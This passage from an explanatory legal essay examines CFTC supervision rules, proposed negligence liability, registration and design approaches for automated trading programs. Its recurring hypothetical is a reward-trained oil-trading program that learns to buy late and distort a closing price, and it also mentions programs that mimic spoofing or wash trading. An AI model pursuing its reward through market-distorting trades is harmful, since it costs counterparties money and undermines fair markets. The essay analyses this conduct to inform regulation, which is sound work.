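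In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding registrants that existing obligations still apply when a firm uses artificial intelligence. The staff said they expected firms to assess the risks and update their policies, controls and systems where necessary. The advisory created no new duties, but on Scopino's account of the standard, a reasonably prudent registrant would have read it, so a firm that ignored it would find it harder to defend its supervision as reasonable.

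### Limits that Scopino admits

Regulation 166.3 applies only to registrants, so the CFTC could not use it directly against the oil firm if the firm did not have to register. The CFTC might still pursue the registered broker that handled the firm's orders, but that broker may know nothing about the swap or how the firm trained its program.

Traders who lost money because of the false closing price could not sue under the rule, because courts have held that it gives them no right to. The CFTC can obtain repayment for victims, as it did from FXCM and FXDD. But it was easy to identify those dealers' customers and calculate what each had lost, whereas a distorted oil price affects many strangers, some of whom gain from it.

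Scopino also concedes that the rule may be too vague to set specific, uniform standards for trading programs. The cases offer little guidance on how long a firm should test a learning program or how much late buying should trigger an alert. A firm might discover what the CFTC considers reasonable only after its program has caused trouble.

Fines for poor supervision are not always small, though some people may think the charge is too mild for conduct that distorted a market. As a rough comparison, FXCM was fined $6 million for poor supervision in 2011, and CFTC (2017) announced a $7 million penalty against FXCM, its parent company and two founders for defrauding customers. The fraud settlement, however, also barred the firm and the founders from registering with the CFTC.

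The most serious legal weakness is that Scopino's main examples are settlements. FXCM and Open E Cry neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings, and no judge tested the agency's reading of the rule in those cases. Scopino also notes that most decisions under Regulation 166.3 involved some underlying violation. A firm whose program had merely imitated an offence could argue in court that LFG and FCStone do not settle the matter, and that it had supervised its staff reasonably and been unlucky. Scopino therefore thinks a more explicit rule would be useful.

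### When a diligent firm's program still does harm

Even if a court fully accepted Scopino's reading, a firm that supervised its staff diligently would not be liable for what its program did. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposed a different test in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021). He would treat an algorithm's conduct as the corporation's own when the corporation controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. The oil firm chose the program's reward, could switch it off and stood to profit from its trades. Under this test, the late buying would therefore count as the firm's act, however well it had supervised its developers.

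That alone would not prove price manipulation, which also requires specific intent. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argued that the law could treat some algorithms as part of a corporation's mind. A court that accepted this might look for the firm's purpose in the program as well as in its staff. It would then have to decide what counts as a purpose in software that has learned only which trades earn rewards.

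Diamantis's approach would spare the CFTC from having to show which precaution a prudent firm would have taken. It would also give firms a reason to prevent harm that no existing industry standard covers. But a firm could be held liable for conduct it had done everything reasonable to prevent. Scopino's approach avoids that problem and would require less of the courts, since the CFTC already enforces the duty to supervise. Under his approach, though, the oil firm could keep its $100,000 if its supervision was good enough, and the traders on the other side would bear the loss.

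## Changing the rules where supervision falls short

Regulation 166.3 does not cover firms that have no duty to register, and it gives the people they harm no right to sue. Scopino suggests several changes to the rules, ranging from a clearer duty to supervise to a new kind of liability for manipulation. The CFTC could make some of these changes itself, but others would need an Act of Congress.

### A clearer duty and a right to sue

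The smallest change would be a CFTC rule for automated trading. It would require every registrant that uses a trading program to have policies that stop the staff who program and operate it from allowing trades that would be illegal if the law ignored state of mind. The firm could be charged with failure to supervise if poor oversight let the program distort a price or trade in a way that resembles wash trading, spoofing or banging the close. The CFTC would no longer have to rely on settlements such as those with LFG and FCStone.

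The CFTC deliberately kept Regulation 166.3 general, however, and may not want to add a detailed list, so Scopino suggests it could ask the National Futures Association to write the details. In its notice on supervising electronic currency platforms, the association already tells members that slippage should help customers as often as it hurts them. It could use a similar notice to explain how to monitor a trading program. Scopino also mentions combining a general duty with a list of specific requirements that regulators could add to. In 2011, a panel advising the CFTC suggested some possible requirements, including limits on order size, limits on positions during the day and a "kill button".

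Congress could also let injured traders sue registrants for poor supervision. In the invented oil case, the obvious plaintiff would be the other party to the swap, because the false closing price cost it $100,000. That party would still have to prove that the firm supervised its staff poorly.

### Liability for careless manipulation

For those who find a supervision charge too mild, Scopino proposes rules that would make a firm liable for price manipulation or wash trading by its program even if the firm was only negligent. He thinks such rules would be most justified where the CFTC finds that a practice disrupts markets or distorts prices even when nobody intends it.

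Scopino's precedent is section 4o(1)(B) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which bans fraud by advisers and fund operators without requiring scienter. The Act therefore already sets a lower standard of fault for certain groups in the market. Scopino would create another such group by having firms register under labels such as "ATS floor traders" (ATS stands for automated trading system). The negligence rule would apply to these "ATS registrants".

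A negligence rule would cover some cases that a supervision rule misses, such as when someone working alone designs a program carelessly. It would also make the charge manipulation itself rather than failure to supervise.

The CFTC probably could not do all this alone. Congress wrote section 4o(1)(B) and defined spoofing by the intent to cancel, and an agency can hardly delete that requirement from a statute. Scopino accepts that Congress might have to amend the Act. Amending it looks even safer since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

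In his Columbia article, Scopino adds that a negligence standard would work only if the CFTC published best practices, perhaps together with the industry. These would cover how long to test a program, how to monitor it, when to shut it off and what to do in a crisis. A court could then compare a firm's conduct with a written standard.

### Registering firms, sellers and programmers

The CFTC uses registration to learn who is active in the market and to screen their backgrounds. Scopino thinks Congress should require, or at least seriously consider requiring, all firms that use automated trading systems to register, including those that trade only their own money.

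He argues from the history of floor traders, who bought and sold for themselves in exchange trading pits. Congress long saw no need to register them because they had no customers. In 1989, after an undercover FBI operation in Chicago, prosecutors announced the indictments of 46 floor traders and floor brokers. Some of the traders had helped brokers cheat customers. Congress made floor traders register in 1992.

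The comparison is imperfect because Congress acted on evidence of actual misconduct, whereas Scopino relied partly on malfunctions that had already disrupted markets and partly on what programs might do later.

The existing floor trader category would suit firms with trading privileges on an exchange, but some firms access the exchange through a broker's membership instead. Scopino suggests Congress might need to create a new category for them. The CFTC could also study whether to exempt small users, just as the Act already exempts advisers who have advised no more than fifteen people in a year and do not advertise themselves as advisers.

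Companies that sell trading software may already have to register. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the seller of Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, was a commodity trading advisor. Scopino reads the case as covering anyone who sells software that places futures trades automatically or gives advice about them. He is less certain about a company that supplies one algorithm for a larger system, since it could argue that the algorithm gives no advice by itself. He would not yet require sellers of software that only solicits customers to register, because he knew of no evidence that they had caused harm and the firms that use such software are already regulated.

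Two smaller changes would bring more individuals under the rules. At present, a person can count as an "associated person" of a registrant by supervising people who do certain work, such as soliciting customers. Scopino would extend this to anyone who supervises a computer program that does the same work. He would also widen the definition of "principal", which covers people with influence over a registrant, to include the programmers who design or modify its trading systems.

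### Identifying programs without making them legal persons

In 2013, the CFTC asked whether trading programs should carry identification so that firms and exchanges could find a malfunctioning one faster. Scopino supports the idea and thinks it could grow into a "pseudo-registration" system. A program might have to pass competence tests and contain certain ethical rules, and the CFTC could bar an unfit program from the market.

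None of this would make the program a legal person. A car needs a number plate and may have to pass an inspection, but nobody can sue the car. Similarly, the CFTC could ban a program and still hold only people and companies responsible for the harm it did. A learning program would be harder to inspect than a car because it may change after passing inspection. In 2013, the CFTC asked how much an algorithm must change before it needs a new identifier.

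The Florida article leaves the question of personhood aside, but the Columbia article discusses it using the work of the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White. Chopra and White would treat programs as dependent legal persons, which have rights and duties but need someone else to act for them, as companies and children do. They suggest two ways to give a program's liability a financial effect. A public register could insure programs and compensate the people they harm, or courts could hold owners and users liable under doctrines such as negligent supervision.

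Scopino prefers the second option. Trading programs have no money of their own to pay fines, and he doubts that programs of the time could fear punishment or understand that they had done wrong. If the oil program were a legal person, the firm could also give it too little money to pay for the damage, unless the law required insurance.

The debate predates trading programs that learn. In 1992, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else. He answered the objection that it could not pay for its mistakes by suggesting that it might carry insurance. In 2011, F. Patrick Hubbard argued that a machine could deserve personhood if it could think and communicate in complex ways, had a sense of itself and its own plans, and could live in a community with others. A regulator can decide who should pay for a distorted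 oil price without answering Hubbard's question of what a machine is owed.

Recent writers mostly reach Scopino's conclusion. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. AI agents sometimes have no such human behind them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate a program's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court could treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person or company, without giving the program any rights.

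### Building market rules into a program

Liability would matter less if a program could not break the rules. *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, describes three ways to build rules into a program, and Scopino applies them to futures trading.

In a top-down approach, programmers write the prohibition into the software, instructing a trading program never to trade with its owner or anyone its owner controls. For example, the program could check each order against those of the firm's other programs and block any that would match.

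In a bottom-up approach, the program learns the prohibition gradually, as a child might. Its developers could place it in a simulated market with other programs and reward it for acceptable behaviour. David Byrd used this approach in an experiment where a penalty taught a trading program to stop spoofing.

The virtue-based approach combines the two. Programmers teach the program a general principle, such as that traders must compete openly on the exchange. The program infers from this that traders may not arrange deals in advance, and then that trading with itself at a fixed price is a prearranged deal.

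Scopino does not choose among these approaches and thinks a mixture might work best. The top-down approach suits wash trading, because a firm knows which accounts it controls. It suits spoofing much less well, because that offence depends on intent. The virtue-based approach requires the most capable software, which must reason from a rule's purpose to a case the rule does not mention. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for designing AI agents to obey human laws. It concerns agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and so could at least read the rule.

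### Regulation AT and what replaced it

In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have put part of Scopino's registration plan into effect. Certain firms that traded automatically with their own money would have had to register, and registering would have brought them under Regulation 166.3. Trading firms, brokers and exchanges would each have had to check orders before they reached the market. The proposal did not include negligence liability for manipulation.

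The industry objected strongly. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency received 54 comment letters on the proposal and another 19 after a public meeting in 2016. Critics opposed the registration plan, the uniform controls, and a requirement that firms hand over their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC reduced the three levels of control to two in November 2016, but commenters still thought the benefits did not justify the costs.

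The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two. It also said it would not pursue proposals to make more classes of traders register, which ruled out a central part of Scopino's plan. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT was based on the wrong assumption that automated trading is riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have written a fixed list of controls from 2015 into the rules. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, citing Knight Capital, a securities firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error.

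The CFTC instead proposed three principles for exchanges and adopted them that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, they must apply risk controls to every electronic order, and they must report significant disruptions to the CFTC. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020) noted that exchanges would not be strictly liable if a disruption happened despite their controls. Behnam complained that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges.

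These principles do little about Scopino's problem because they mainly address events such as a flood of messages that slows an exchange. The oil program's purchases might pass every control, since each was a valid order at a real price.

Michael Selig, the current CFTC chairman, also favours general principles, according to *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). But some questions that the CFTC set aside in 2020 have returned. Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026) reported that the task force would help develop a regulatory framework for AI and autonomous systems, among other subjects. At a forum on October 28, 2026, Selig asked whether developers of trading agents should register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer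 behind its trades. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reported his view that the present framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. Scopino raised much the same questions about registration and identification in 2015.

### Negligence or strict liability

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) give a more general defence of Scopino's approach. They compare an AI program to an agent that acts for someone, creates risks and has no intentions. Where the law would require intent or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. They argue that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

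They also suggest that courts could presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This goes further than Scopino does. If a court attributed that presumed intent to the oil firm, the CFTC might be able to prove price manipulation even if the firm had supervised its staff well.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law usually requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring innocent and useful conduct. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. This argument is convincing for the program but less so for its owner, because a trading firm that fears liability may trade less, and other traders may then find it harder to buy and sell.

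Advocates of strict liability would make the owner or manufacturer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The law professor David Vladeck argued for this in 2014 for driverless-car accidents that nobody can explain. He reasoned that the victim is not at fault and that a manufacturer can spread the cost among its customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two standards differ. Suppose a false closing price costs other people $1 million, and the oil firm's program has a 10% chance of causing one in any year. A cap on late buying would cost the firm $20,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1%. The cap prevents $90,000 of expected harm a year for $20,000, so a firm without it would probably be negligent. Other traders bear the remaining $10,000 of expected annual harm under negligence, while the firm bears it under strict liability. If the program's honest profit were only $5,000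 a year, strict liability would give the firm a reason to switch it off, but negligence would not.

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a Senate bill of December 2023, proposed a compromise for securities law. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the scienter requirement and made a person strictly liable unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. That exception makes the standard close to negligence, though the firm would probably have to prove that it had taken care. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

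Scopino's main argument for a negligence standard is deterrence. The standard gives even people who meant no harm a reason to test and monitor their programs, and requires only that they act reasonably. But honest firms would also have to pay for tests, alerts and records, and they might worry that a court would judge their precautions with hindsight.

A harder problem is to say which trades are harmful once intent no longer matters.

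| Practice | What a rule without intent might cover | Honest trading it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | Two programs with one owner trade with each other | Separate strategies that meet by chance |
| Banging the close | A firm trades more than a set amount in the last minutes | A fund that needs to trade at the closing price |
| Spoofing | A program quickly cancels large orders while its small orders on the other side fill | A dealer that withdraws its offers when the price changes |
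| Price manipulation | A firm's trades cause an artificial price | A large ordinary purchase that moves the price |

Requiring carelessness would protect some of these honest traders, since a firm would not be liable merely because its trades fitted the pattern. But it would not settle what makes a price artificial. The CFTC lost its case against Donald Wilson and DRW partly on that point, and a lower standard of fault would not have helped it there.

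A negligence rule would be easiest to write for wash trading, because a firm can detect and stop trades between its own programs. It would be hardest to write for spoofing, because only intent distinguishes spoofing from ordinary cancellations. The CFTC could set a numerical limit on late buying like the oil firm's, but it would first have to decide how much an honest trader may need to buy at the close.
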